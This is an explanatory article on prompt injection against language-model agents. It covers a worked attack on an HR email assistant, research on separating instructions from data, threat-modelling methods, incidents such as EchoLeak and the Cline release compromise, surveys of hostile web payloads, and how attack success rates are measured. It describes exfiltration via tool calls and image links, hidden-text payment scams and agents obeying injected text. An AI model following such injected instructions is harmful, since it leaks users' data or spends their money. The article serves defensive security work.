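# Defending AI Systems Against Prompt Injection: Threats, Architecture, Engineering and Governance

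## What prompt injection is and why it resists a simple fix

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. The attacker writes an instruction into text that the model should only process, such as a web page it has to summarise, and the model follows the instruction. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares the attack to phishing, except that it deceives a model instead of a person.

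The damage from an injected instruction depends on what the software around the model can do. A chatbot that follows the instruction produces a misleading answer. An agent, a language model that works in a loop and can call tools, may forward a confidential file or delete a database row.

### One pass through an agent's loop

A company might give its HR department an AI assistant that can read the user's mailbox, look up staff records and send email. A user asks it to summarise the new messages. One is from a stranger and includes a paragraph asking for a particular employee's record to be sent to an outside address.

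Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, divide the work of an agent into a repeating cycle of prompts, tool calls and tool results, with optional stages for reasoning and for fetching documents. For the email assistant the cycle runs like this:

1. The software assembles a first input from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of the three tools and the user's request.
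2. From this input the model generates a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the mailbox tool and the messages to fetch.
3. Ordinary software carries out the call. The model has no access to the mailbox except through such calls.
4. The software appends the messages, the stranger's among them, to the earlier input and passes the whole back to the model.
5. The model generates the next step. This ought to be the summary. If the stranger's paragraph takes effect, it is a call to the staff-records tool.
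6. The software runs that call as well and appends the record. The model then generates a call to the mail tool, with the record in the body and the stranger's address in the recipient field.

The attacker has not logged in anywhere, and every tool has worked as its developers intended. The failure appears in step 5, but step 4 causes it. A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words in numerical form. The system prompt, the user's request and the stranger's email are all part of that sequence. Developers put markers between the parts to label, for example, one as the user's and another as a tool result, and they train models to give the parts different authority. But the markers are tokens too. The model learned in training how to respond to them, and no mechanism in the software forces it to follow them.

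That habit is weaker than it looks. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained classifiers on the internal states of language models. They used the same neutral text under different role markers, so the classifiers could learn only the marker's effect. When text sounded like a user but was marked as a tool result, the classifiers still identified it mostly as user text. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. The method needs access to a model's internals, so it cannot test closed commercial models directly.

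### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, would abandon a translation task when the text to be translated contained instructions to do so. The programmer Simon Willison proposed calling this "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) and popularized the term, though he later credited a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, with using it earlier, on 13 May of that year. The company Preamble had reported the flaw privately to OpenAI on 3 May, according to its paper *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*.

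Goodside's examples are direct injections, because the hostile text arrived in the user's own turn. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect injection, in which the attacker leaves the instruction in material that the system will read later while working for someone else. They demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications of their own. Their targets also included email assistants, and an assistant able to send mail could pass the injected text on to other mailboxes, as a computer worm does. The stranger's message to the personnel department is an indirect injection whose victim is the user.

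In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to make the model break its developer's rules, for instance by getting it to explain how to make a weapon. Willison (2024) complained that people kept confusing jailbreaks with prompt injection. He counts an attack as prompt injection only if the application joins trusted and untrusted text, a test that maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes. By that test, a hostile user of a translation service can commit prompt injection, whereas OpenAI reserves the term for attacks by a third party. The two definitions differ only on direct injection, and both cover the stranger's email.

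This distinction matters in practice because developers train models against jailbreaks by teaching them to refuse harmful requests, but the request in the stranger's email is not harmful in itself. Personnel staff send records to people every day. The request is illegitimate because of who wrote it, which may not be clear from the wording.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

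Willison named prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on websites. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. A carelessly written website builds a command by pasting a visitor's input into the middle of the command text. A visitor who types the right punctuation can end the field the developer meant them to fill and start a new command, which the database then runs.

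Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program sends the database a command with an empty slot, and the database fixes the command's structure before the visitor's text goes into the slot. The text therefore remains a value whatever characters it contains, and nobody has to recognise malicious input. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) finds the same pattern in related attacks: non-executable memory countered buffer overflows, in which an attacker's data spills over into a program's control state, and output encoding countered the injection of scripts into web pages. In each case, structural separation succeeded where attempts to detect bad input had not.

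Willison at first hoped for the same remedy, an interface with one field for instructions and another for data. By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current language models. One OpenAI model already offered two such fields, but it still followed instructions in the data field.

SQL has a formal grammar, so a parser can decide which characters of a command are code before anything runs. Prompt injection is harder to fix because natural language has no grammar that lets a parser separate instructions from other text. For example, "please send the file to Anna" is an instruction if the user types it, a fact to report if it appears in the minutes of a meeting, and text to translate if the task is translation. A language model also has no separate stage for identifying instructions before it acts, since every new token depends on everything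 that came before it.

Even if models could tell instructions from data perfectly, agents would still sometimes have to act on what they read. Wang and colleagues call such work context-dependent and give the example of a program that must follow a configuration file. Similarly, a user who tells an email assistant to do whatever a colleague asks in her message has reasonably turned data into an instruction. The software must then work out how far that permission extends, including whether it covers the next message in the mailbox. OpenAI advises against telling an agent to review one's emails and take whatever action is needed, because such a broad order makes it easier for hidden instructions to influence the agent.

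### The confused deputy

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection may lead security professionals who know the latter to expect a similar fix. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, proposes a different model, the confused deputy. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using privileges they lack themselves. The email assistant fits this model because it has permission to open staff records, and the stranger, who doesn't, gets the assistant to open them.

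Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, for example by making the program check whose authority each request rests on. David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable" because it only predicts the next token and does not distinguish data from instructions. He therefore advises anyone who connects a model to tools to plan for an attacker who can use those tools directly, to protect the tools with safeguards that do not depend on a model, and to treat the remaining risk as ongoing. If an organisation cannot tolerate that risk, he writes, the task may not suit a language model.

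He says only that prompt injection *may* never have a complete fix. The argument shows that today's models contain no built-in boundary, but it can't establish how often they fail in practice or whether a different design would do better, which would have to be measured.

### Measuring the separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, made the first attempt to put a number on the problem. They treat a language model as a function $g$ with two arguments, one for instructions and one for data. Take a task $s$, some data $d$ and a short extra instruction $x$ that has nothing to do with the task. Add $x$ to the instructions and record what the model produces, then add it to the data instead and compare:

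$$\mathrm{sep}(g) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,d,x)}\; D\big(g(s,\, x+d),\; g(s+x,\, d)\big)$$

Here $D$ measures how much the two output distributions differ, and the score is the average over many triples. A model that concatenates its two arguments produces the same output either way, so it scores zero.

Nobody can compute this exactly for a real model, so a practical score is used instead. Each extra instruction has a one-word answer that is unlikely to appear by accident. In one example, the task is to judge the mood of a sentence about a product launch, and the extra instruction asks what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the question. Among the cases where the model answers the question when it is in the instructions, the score measures how often the model does not answer when the same question is in the data.

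On 9,160 such items, the nine models of the time scored between 13.3% and 73.2%, and the larger or newer models in a family tended to score lower. A carefully worded prompt that told the model what was data and what was not raised GPT-4's score from 20.8% to 95.3%. This is the paper's most encouraging result, but GPT-4 had helped to generate the test items, and it still carried out hundreds of instructions that it should have ignored. Seven smaller models gained much less from better prompts. Further training raised their average score from 37.5% to 95.5%, but it also made them less likely to carry out extra instructions when they *should* have done so, with the share falling from 67.8% to 50.0%.

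The one-word test is also somewhat crude. *SecOPD* (2026), a later paper on training models against injection, points out that matching a word can overstate failures, since a model may quote the injected instruction without following it. The extra instructions are also harmless questions that nobody tuned to the model under test, so a high score doesn't predict how the model would fare against a determined attacker.

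Two lines of work have made progress since. One changes the model itself. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it, and a word normally gets the same embedding wherever it comes from. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embeddings of all data tokens by a fixed 90 degrees, so the same word has a different embedding when it appears in data. The surrounding software decides which tokens count as data, and an attacker's text cannot change that decision. In models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, separation scores were 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than in the same models with ordinary embeddings. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of indirect injections and from 45% to 36% on another.

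These results show that a model can have a built-in distinction between instructions and data, contrary to the next-token argument. But the model still followed a good part of the injected instructions, so a reliable label does not yet protect a model as well as a parameterised query protects a database. The query prevents the database from running the data as a command, while the label only makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the data.

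The other line of work asks what a model does with the text when it does not follow it. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, asked models to list all universities in a passage into which they had inserted a question about Stanford's home state. A model that answers "California" has followed the injected text. A model that adds Stanford to its list has treated it as data, which is correct. A model that leaves Stanford out has ignored it, and the 2024 test could not tell this apart from the correct response. Across 48 combinations of models, reasoning settings and defences, none did well at both resisting the inserted text and preserving it:

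| Model | Did not follow the inserted text | Did not drop the inserted text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, no defence | 47.8% | 96.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign, a training defence | 99.3% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 67.7% |

These figures can't be compared with the 2024 scores because the tasks differ, and the inserted texts were again fixed in advance. They do suggest that larger models are no longer always worse at separating instructions from data. Within Anthropic's Claude family, resistance rose with size from 69.3% to 85.2%. However, some of the apparent progress comes from models that drop any text that looks like an instruction. An email assistant that does this may leave a supplier's request for payment by Friday out of its summary.

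### In-band and out-of-band defences

Telephone networks once had a similar problem. They carried control tones on the same channel as the caller's voice, so callers could forge the tones, and the industry eventually moved them to a separate channel. Narisetty and colleagues apply the terms "in-band" and "out-of-band" to defences for language models. An in-band defence relies on a model to recognise or resist malicious text. Examples include warnings in the prompt, special training and a second model that screens incoming mail. An out-of-band defence is a restriction that ordinary software outside the model enforces, whatever the injected text has led the model to attempt.

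No in-band defence currently comes with a guarantee, which is serious because an attacker whose first email fails can send another. Narisetty and colleagues go further, concluding from the 2024 measurements that separation cannot be enforced inside the model and must therefore be enforced outside it. The evidence does not establish that enforcement inside the model is impossible. Zverev and colleagues themselves wrote that experiments of this kind can never prove that, and the same research group produced the rotated embeddings a year later.

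For the personnel department, an out-of-band defence might be a rule in the mail tool that rejects any message containing a staff record unless the recipient is inside the company. The theft would then fail even if the model generated exactly the call the stranger wanted. The rule would not stop an email that got the assistant to give the user a false summary, because a summary involves no outgoing mail. Greshake and colleagues had already described this kind of manipulation. The rule would also block a user who has good reason to send a record to an outside payroll firm.

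## Building a threat model from channels, capabilities and recorded attacks

A rule that keeps staff records inside the company stops one attack on the HR department's assistant but not others. To find the others before an attacker does, security teams write a threat model, which describes what someone could want from a system, how they could influence it and what harm could follow. Most of this work requires no knowledge of language models.

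### Tracing paths from source to sink

The team first lists its assets, the things worth protecting. Staff records come first, then the contents of the mailbox and the department's credibility as a sender, since colleagues tend to follow instructions in emails from HR. The accuracy of what the assistant tells its user is also an asset, but teams easily leave it off the list because nobody can steal it.

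Next, the team decides how far to trust each input. Wang and colleagues class the developer's and the user's prompts as trusted and the results of tool calls as untrusted. They put training data and knowledge-base documents in between, because most researchers treat these as safe but some have attacked through them. Trust should depend on who can write to a source, even if the company owns it. An incoming email is plainly untrusted. A staff record in the company's own database also calls for caution if employees can fill in a free-text field, because hundreds of people may then be able to write to it.

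The team then looks for sources and sinks, a method that OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) borrows from software security. An attack needs both a source, where an attacker can influence the system, and a sink, an action that does harm if misdirected. The assistant's most obvious sink is the mail tool, but the answer on the user's screen can be one too. If the chat window displays images from the web, an attacker can get the model to write an image address that contains a stolen record. The user's browser then sends the record to the attacker's server when it loads the image, even if the user doesn't click anything.

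For the email assistant, the main paths look like this:

| Source | Who can write there | Sink | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming email | Anyone who has the address | Mail tool, outside recipient | A staff record leaves the company |
| Incoming email | Anyone who has the address | Image address in the answer | The user's browser sends the record out |
| Email from a colleague | The colleague, and anyone whose text she forwards | Mail tool, inside recipient | The injected text spreads to other mailboxes |
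| Free-text field in a staff record | The employee concerned | Answer on the screen | The user acts on a false summary |
| Text the user pastes in | The user, or whoever wrote the original | Any of the above | Any of the above |

The table doesn't cover the attacker's capabilities, so the team has to state them separately. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes automated attacks that assume different levels of access to the model. One adds random tokens to the injected text and keeps them if they raise the probability of success, which an attacker can do only with access to the model's probability scores. In another, the attacker sees only the text the system generates. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 28 assumed no access to the model's internals.

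The stranger who writes to the HR department sees even less, perhaps only whether a record arrives. But he can often subscribe to the same product and practise the attack on his own account. *LLM Prompt Crafting*, an entry in the attack catalogue kept by MITRE, a US research organisation, notes that attackers may revise a prompt until it works consistently.

He can also send more than one email. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

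$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each malicious email has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 100 emails has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent. A hundred copies of a text that the model ignores may all fail, while an attacker who learns from each failure may succeed more often than this calculation predicts. A threat model should therefore state how many tries it allows the attacker and whether anyone would notice them.

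Finally, the team follows each path from end to end. The attack on the first path in the table succeeds only if the mail filter lets the stranger's message through, the assistant fetches it, the model follows the instruction, the records tool returns the file of someone the user never asked about, and the mail tool accepts an outside address. A defence could stop the attack at any of these five points, and only one of them depends on how the model responds to the text.

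OpenAI reproduces an attack, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that took nearly this route. The email read like a colleague's follow-up on a restructuring. Among ordinary chores, it listed extracting an employee's name and address from the mailbox, and it claimed that the assistant had full authorisation to submit these details to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source on the new-employee process. That figure applies only to this email and this request, which was very broad and happened to suit the attack. Almost every line of the email could have come from a real HR department, so a threat model shouldn't assume that hostile text looks strange.

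### How far to trust the user's own words

It makes sense for an email assistant to treat the user's prompt as trusted, because the mailbox belongs to the user and the assistant couldn't do its job without following the user's instructions. But prompts often include text written by other people. An HR officer might paste in an applicant's cover letter and ask for a summary, or a programmer might copy an error message from a forum along with a stranger's proposed fix. The software marks all of this as the user's turn, so the pasted text carries the user's authority.

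OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* includes a case in which nobody intends an attack. (OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that publishes lists of common software flaws.) A company puts an instruction into a job description to detect applications written by AI. An applicant unaware of the instruction passes it to a language model when he gives the model the description for help with his application.

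"Trusted" implies both that the user has the authority to direct the assistant and that the user wrote everything in the prompt. The first is usually true, but the second is often false. A defence that inspects only tool results relies on the second, so it will never examine the covering letter.

Some interfaces can detect a paste, so a developer could treat only typed text as the user's. But people also paste their own notes, and the assistant would then ignore long instructions that a user had drafted in another program. Uploaded files are easier to handle because they arrive separately from the typed request. For the HR assistant, a sensible threat model would let the user's typed request define the task and treat attachments and long pasted passages like incoming mail. The assistant will still sometimes ignore instructions the user wrote or follow a short pasted passage that someone else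 wrote.

Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, points out that an injection may work without any direct input from the user. For example, an assistant that sorts new mail overnight has only standing instructions, which tend to be broad, and nobody is watching when it reads a stranger's message.

### Two tests for dangerous combinations

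Source-sink analysis takes time, and people add tools to their agents faster than a security team can redraw the table. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers a shortcut. He warns against any agent that combines three capabilities:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out

The HR assistant has all of them. Willison worries mainly about users who assemble their own agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect tools to a model, because no vendor then checks the combination. A single connector can also provide all of them. GitHub's could read both public issues, which anyone can file, and private code. It could also open pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed the private code.

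Willison supports the warning with a list of demonstrations against more than a dozen products since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and Amazon Q. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of the vulnerabilities, usually by closing the route through which the data left. Fixes of that kind leave the model as vulnerable to injected instructions as before.

However, the trifecta tests only for the risk of data theft, and attackers have other goals. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler in July 2026, describes a website posing as the documentation for a Python library. The attacker used hidden text to tell visiting agents that they could fix an error by buying a $3 licence. An agent that can browse and pay could lose its owner's money this way without having access to private data, so Willison's test would not flag it. The test would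 also miss an attack that tells an agent to delete its owner's files.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) draws on the trifecta and covers more. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- **[A]** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **[B]** it has access to sensitive systems or private data
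- **[C]** it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three, and can't start again with an empty context window, should not run autonomously. It needs a person's approval for its actions or some other reliable check. "Change state" covers payments and deletions, so the purchasing agent needs all three if its developers count a wallet as a sensitive system.

Meta's example is an email assistant that must not forward the user's inbox to a spammer. Its developers can drop [A] by letting it read mail only from trustworthy senders, drop [B] by running it without real data, or restrict [C] by letting it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An HR department's assistant needs real data, so dropping [B] would defeat its purpose. Restricting senders also leaves a gap, because a trusted colleague may forward a stranger's text, and the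 email worm that Greshake and colleagues described would arrive from such a colleague.

Even a design that follows the rule can mislead its user. Zscaler found a second site that imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text instructing models to recommend it as the authoritative address. An agent that only reads web pages and answers questions has only property [A]. If it recommends the fake site, the user may log in there and lose the account. An HR assistant with no mail tool could also report that a supplier has changed its bank details, and the user would make the payment. In both cases the user trusts the answer and takes the harmful action outside the software.

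Meta acknowledges this gap and lists misinformation in the agent's response among the "lower consequence" outcomes that the rule does not address. That label is more appropriate for a wrong restaurant recommendation than for false bank account details. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes the rule's diagram as marking every pair of properties "Safe", but Meta cautions in the text that designs that satisfy the rule can still fail.

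The phrase "within a session" also needs care, because saved notes can carry an instruction from one session to another. Suppose an agent reads the web in the morning and saves notes, and a new session that afternoon opens the notes and also has access to the staff records and the mail tool. Each session seems to have only two properties. But the notes may contain an instruction from a web page, so the afternoon session has property [A] too. The rule holds only if developers keep track of who wrote the notes' contents, and pasted text raises the same question.

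### What the catalogues add

A team working from its own imagination will miss some attacks, and public catalogues of known attacks can help it find them. LLM01, the first entry in OWASP's list of the main risks for applications built on language models, gives short scenarios that a team can compare with its own table. In one, a web page gets a summarising model to insert an image that leaks the conversation. LLM01 also advises testers to treat the model as an untrusted user, which is consistent with David C's advice to plan for an attacker who can use the tools directly.

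MITRE's ATLAS catalogue gives each attack technique on AI systems an identifier, so that vendors and customers can refer to the same technique in their reports and incident logs. It divides prompt injection into three forms, including *Direct* and *Indirect*. *Direct* covers an adversary who uses the model themselves, including to generate harmful content, so it includes much of what Willison would call jailbreaking. *Indirect* covers instructions that arrive through a separate channel, such as a database or website.

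The third form, MITRE's *Triggered*, involves timing, which the table of paths has no column for. Hostile text may already be in the victim's environment, where it has no effect until a user's action or another event sets it off. An email could sit unread in the HR mailbox for weeks and take effect only when someone asks the assistant about parental leave. A team that tests each message only on arrival would miss the attack, and an investigator would have to search far back to find its origin. MITRE adds that an injection can affect a whole session, so the harmful step may come several requests after the model read the text.

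ATLAS also grades how far each technique has moved from theory into use. In the copy of its data that PromptRiskDB, a third-party site, maintains, direct injection is graded "realized", while PromptRiskDB's *Indirect* grades indirect injection only as "demonstrated". In one case listed there, from February 2026, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer used a web page to inject instructions into OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. PromptRiskDB labels the case an exercise. The copy can be out of date, but the grades at least separate what researchers have shown from what criminals have done. Neither catalogue records how often any technique occurs, so a team can use them to check its list of paths for omissions but not to rank the paths by likelihood.

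### From demonstration to incident

The best-known demonstration is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. It targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's email and documents. The attacker only had to send an email. The recipient did not have to click anything, and the attack took effect when they later asked Copilot a question on a related subject.

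Several boundaries failed in turn. Microsoft had a classifier to catch injected instructions, but the attacker worded the email as if it were meant for the human reader, and it passed. Copilot's search then placed the attacker's email in the same context as internal documents. The model followed the email's instruction and wrote confidential material into a web address. A filter that should have removed outside links did not recognise this link's format. The browser would load images only from approved addresses, but one approved Microsoft service could forward the request to the attacker.

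This attack follows the second path in the table, from an incoming email to an image in the answer. Each protection had a flaw that might have mattered little alone, but the attacker needed all of them to fail in the same conversation. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers. Within days, Willison listed the Copilot exploit beside two others from the preceding weeks, against GitHub's connector and GitLab's chatbot.

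Coding agents give attackers more to exploit, because they run commands and can often reach passwords. Willison, in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, reports a 2025 demonstration by the company PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's programming environment. A web page that looked like a guide to connecting two products contained an instruction in type one pixel high. The agent collected credentials and code from the user's workspace and sent them out by opening a malicious site in its browser.

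In February 2026, a real attack followed the disclosure of a prompt injection flaw in the development process of Cline, a popular coding agent. Cline's makers had set a language model to sort bug reports filed on GitHub. The researcher Adnan Khan found that anyone could put an instruction in a report's title, get the model to run commands, and then exploit weaknesses in the build system to obtain the credentials for publishing new releases. Eight days after he made this public, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. For about eight hours, it installed OpenClaw on the computers of developers who updated.

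OpenClaw is not malware, and the intruder could have chosen something much worse. The injection was also only the first step, since the route from the sorting model to the release credentials depended on conventional security flaws. Khan links the release to the route he had found, but the use of a stolen credential does not prove how it was stolen. With that caveat, this case differs from most recorded attacks because it involved an unknown attacker and affected people who had never used the model that read the bug reports. A threat model that listed only the sorting tool's users would have left those people out.

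### Payloads on the open web

Attackers can leave instructions on a website for any AI agent that visits, without targeting a particular company. In 2026, several groups searched for such text.

In April, the security company Forcepoint published ten examples from live sites. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* classes all of them as attacks. Some clearly are. One page gave step-by-step instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment, and another contained a command to delete files, apparently backups. Other examples look more like jokes or protests. One page forbade models to answer questions about its content and told them to write a poem about corn instead. Its author may have disliked having the site summarised. Another page asked for a secret API key but also told models not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking puzzle. Sewani names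 no victims.

Google published a broader search in the same week. Its researchers scanned Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. They searched for well-known injection phrases, used the Gemini model to judge whether each match was out of place on its page, and then checked the results by hand. They needed the last two steps because most raw matches came from articles *about* prompt injection.

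Much of what remained was pranks, attempts to get models to recommend a business, and notices meant to keep agents away. One site lured agents to a page that never finished loading. Attempts to steal data were few and crude, and none of the advanced methods researchers published in 2025 appeared in significant numbers. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute counts, so the increase could be a few cases or thousands.

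Sewani takes the same templates on several sites as a sign of organised tools, but site owners could equally have copied a joke from one another. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither company found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. However, both searches relied on familiar phrases. The restructuring email that OpenAI reproduced contains none of them, so both searches would have missed a well-written attack of that sort.

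The payment scam that Zscaler reported looks more like a business. Its operator had pushed the site up the search results for a particular software package, and ten code repositories linked to similar sites. Most demands of this kind were for $1 to $5, and a Zscaler director told SC Media he suspected the operator had chosen small amounts to stay below agents' spending limits. The cryptocurrency wallet on the page had received money, but in larger amounts than the scam asked for, so Zscaler thought the payments might belong to earlier schemes. The page showed human visitors the same demand, so even a payment of the right size would not prove that an agent had made it.

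To test whether the sites could work, Zscaler built an agent with a browser and a payment tool and ran it on 26 language models. Four of them paid: two versions of Meta's Llama and two of Google's Gemini. No real money was at stake, and Zscaler had deliberately set no spending limit. No model accepted the false DeBank site when its input also included the genuine site. Without the genuine site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared alongside other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone. These tests measured the behaviour of Zscaler's own agent in a closed environment, although Zscaler calls the results "measurable real-world impact".

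### The missing base rate

Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the largest count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They analysed 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts and confirmed 15,300 injected instructions on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. Most of the instructions came from a small number of templates. About 70% were in parts of the page that browsers never display, such as comments and metadata, and many of the rest were hidden with styling. Their purposes included causing disruption, manipulating reputations, protecting content and detecting bots.

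The same group ran 5,200 trials with 13 models and four ways of presenting a page. Smaller models followed the instructions in up to 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text. They did so less often when the input preserved the page's structure, presumably because comments remained recognisable as comments.

Multiplying one in 100,000 by 8% doesn't give the risk of browsing with an agent, because agents don't visit pages at random and an operator who manipulates search results tries to steer them to the hostile ones. The count also includes many instructions that would do no harm if a model followed them, and it covers only the web. The HR department's main exposure is its mailbox, where an attacker can address one person by name and outside researchers can't look.

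No base rate of successful attacks exists. Calculating one would require knowing how often agents in ordinary use encounter hostile instructions, and how often they follow them and cause harm. The companies that run the agents are best placed to know this. OpenAI says that most of the attempts it knows of to extract secrets from ChatGPT conversations fail because the model refuses, but it doesn't publish the number of attempts or successes. Victims may never find out, because a leaked record is still in the database and a false summary looks like an accurate one.

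Press reports have nevertheless overstated the evidence. Google and Forcepoint found prompt injection text on web pages, but neither showed that anyone's agent had obeyed it. Freestone (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat*, wrote that, according to the two companies, attackers were now using the technique against production systems.

The lack of confirmed losses is only weak reassurance, because people outside these companies can observe so little. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for these attacks, and Google expects attacks to grow as agents become more capable and therefore more worth hijacking. For now, the HR department can rank the paths in its table by how much harm each would do, but it has no reliable figures for how likely each one is.

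## How defences are tested and what an attack success rate means

Nobody outside the companies that run agents knows how often prompt injection succeeds in ordinary use, so most evidence on defences comes from tests. Researchers set up an agent, put hostile text where the agent will read it, and report how often the attacker succeeds as an attack success rate (ASR). Rates for the same model can differ greatly because testers count different things and give the attacker different amounts of help.

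### Attempts, scenarios and completed work

A test consists of scenarios, each of which pairs a request from the user with a goal for the attacker. In one scenario, an HR officer might want a summary of her new mail while the attacker wants an employee's record. The tester can make many attempts at the same scenario, either with new hostile texts or with the same text again, since a model's output varies from run to run. This allows two different rates:

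$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{attempt}}=\frac{\text{successful attempts}}{\text{all attempts}}$$

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{scenario}}(k)=\frac{\text{scenarios with at least one success in } k \text{ attempts}}{\text{all scenarios}}$$

Anthropic reported success rates per attempt and per scenario in the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety document that accompanied the model. An automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. With extended reasoning switched on and no additional safeguards, 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, or about 45 out of 8,000. But these successes occurred in 13 of the 40 scenarios, so the rate per scenario was 32.5%. Quoting only one of these rates makes the model look either almost immune or easy to break.

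The denominator can also exclude attacks that the model never encountered. When Anthropic tested its browser extension, it counted only the attacks each model encountered, because models take different routes through a website and come across different numbers of attacks. Counted this way, 8.0% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded without safeguards. This rate is a fair measure of how the model responds to hostile text, but it does not measure how likely the model is to encounter that text.

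A low ASR is not enough by itself, because an assistant that does nothing gives an attacker nothing to hijack. Testers therefore also measure utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the system completes. They measure it without an attack, to see how much the defence interferes with normal work, and under attack, to see whether the HR officer still gets her summary when the stranger's email is in the mailbox. An assistant that stops with an error message whenever it detects an injection may have high utility without attack but almost none under attack, so a stranger could disable it with one email.

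Benchmarks tend to overstate how much utility a system retains with a defence in place. According to Wang and colleagues, most of them use tasks that the user's prompt specifies completely, so a defence loses no points for discarding any text in a message that resembles an instruction. An HR assistant with such a defence would do well on the benchmark but fail when a user asked it to book the rooms listed in a colleague's email.

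### From one attempt to a hundred

The formula for at least one success in $k$ attempts, $1-(1-p)^k$, holds only if the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. It is tempting to put a published rate for one attempt into it and work out the risk from many. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 show how far off that can be. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, transcribed the chart that Anthropic published at the model's launch. It gave a success rate of 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63.0% at a hundred. The formula fits tolerably at ten attempts but not at a hundred:

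| Attempts | Formula with p = 4.7% | Reported | 63% of scenarios at p = 7.5%, the rest at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% | 63.0% |

The most likely reason is that some scenarios are harder to attack than others. If each attempt in scenario $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, the reported rate is the average of $1-(1-p_i)^k$ over all scenarios. This average is never higher than what the formula gives for the average probability, and the two are equal only if every scenario is equally hard. Attacks succeed in the easy scenarios within the first few attempts, and further successes there don't raise the rate. Later attempts can raise it only in scenarios where the model is much harder to fool.

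The last column of the table illustrates this with an invented mixture. In 63% of the scenarios each attempt succeeds 7.5% of the time, and in the other 37% no attempt succeeds. The mixture comes within a percentage point of all three reported figures, but that doesn't prove that 37% of the scenarios are safe. If attempts there succeeded once in 10,000 tries, the rate at a hundred attempts would rise by less than half a percentage point, and a patient enough attacker would still get through. Dependence between attempts would also flatten the curve, and these averages can't separate the two causes.

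The test of Opus 5 shows the same unevenness. If every attempt had had a 0.56% chance of success, the attacker would have broken about 27 of the 40 scenarios instead of 13. So the average matters less to the HR department than whether its own use of the assistant resembles the scenarios the attacker broke.

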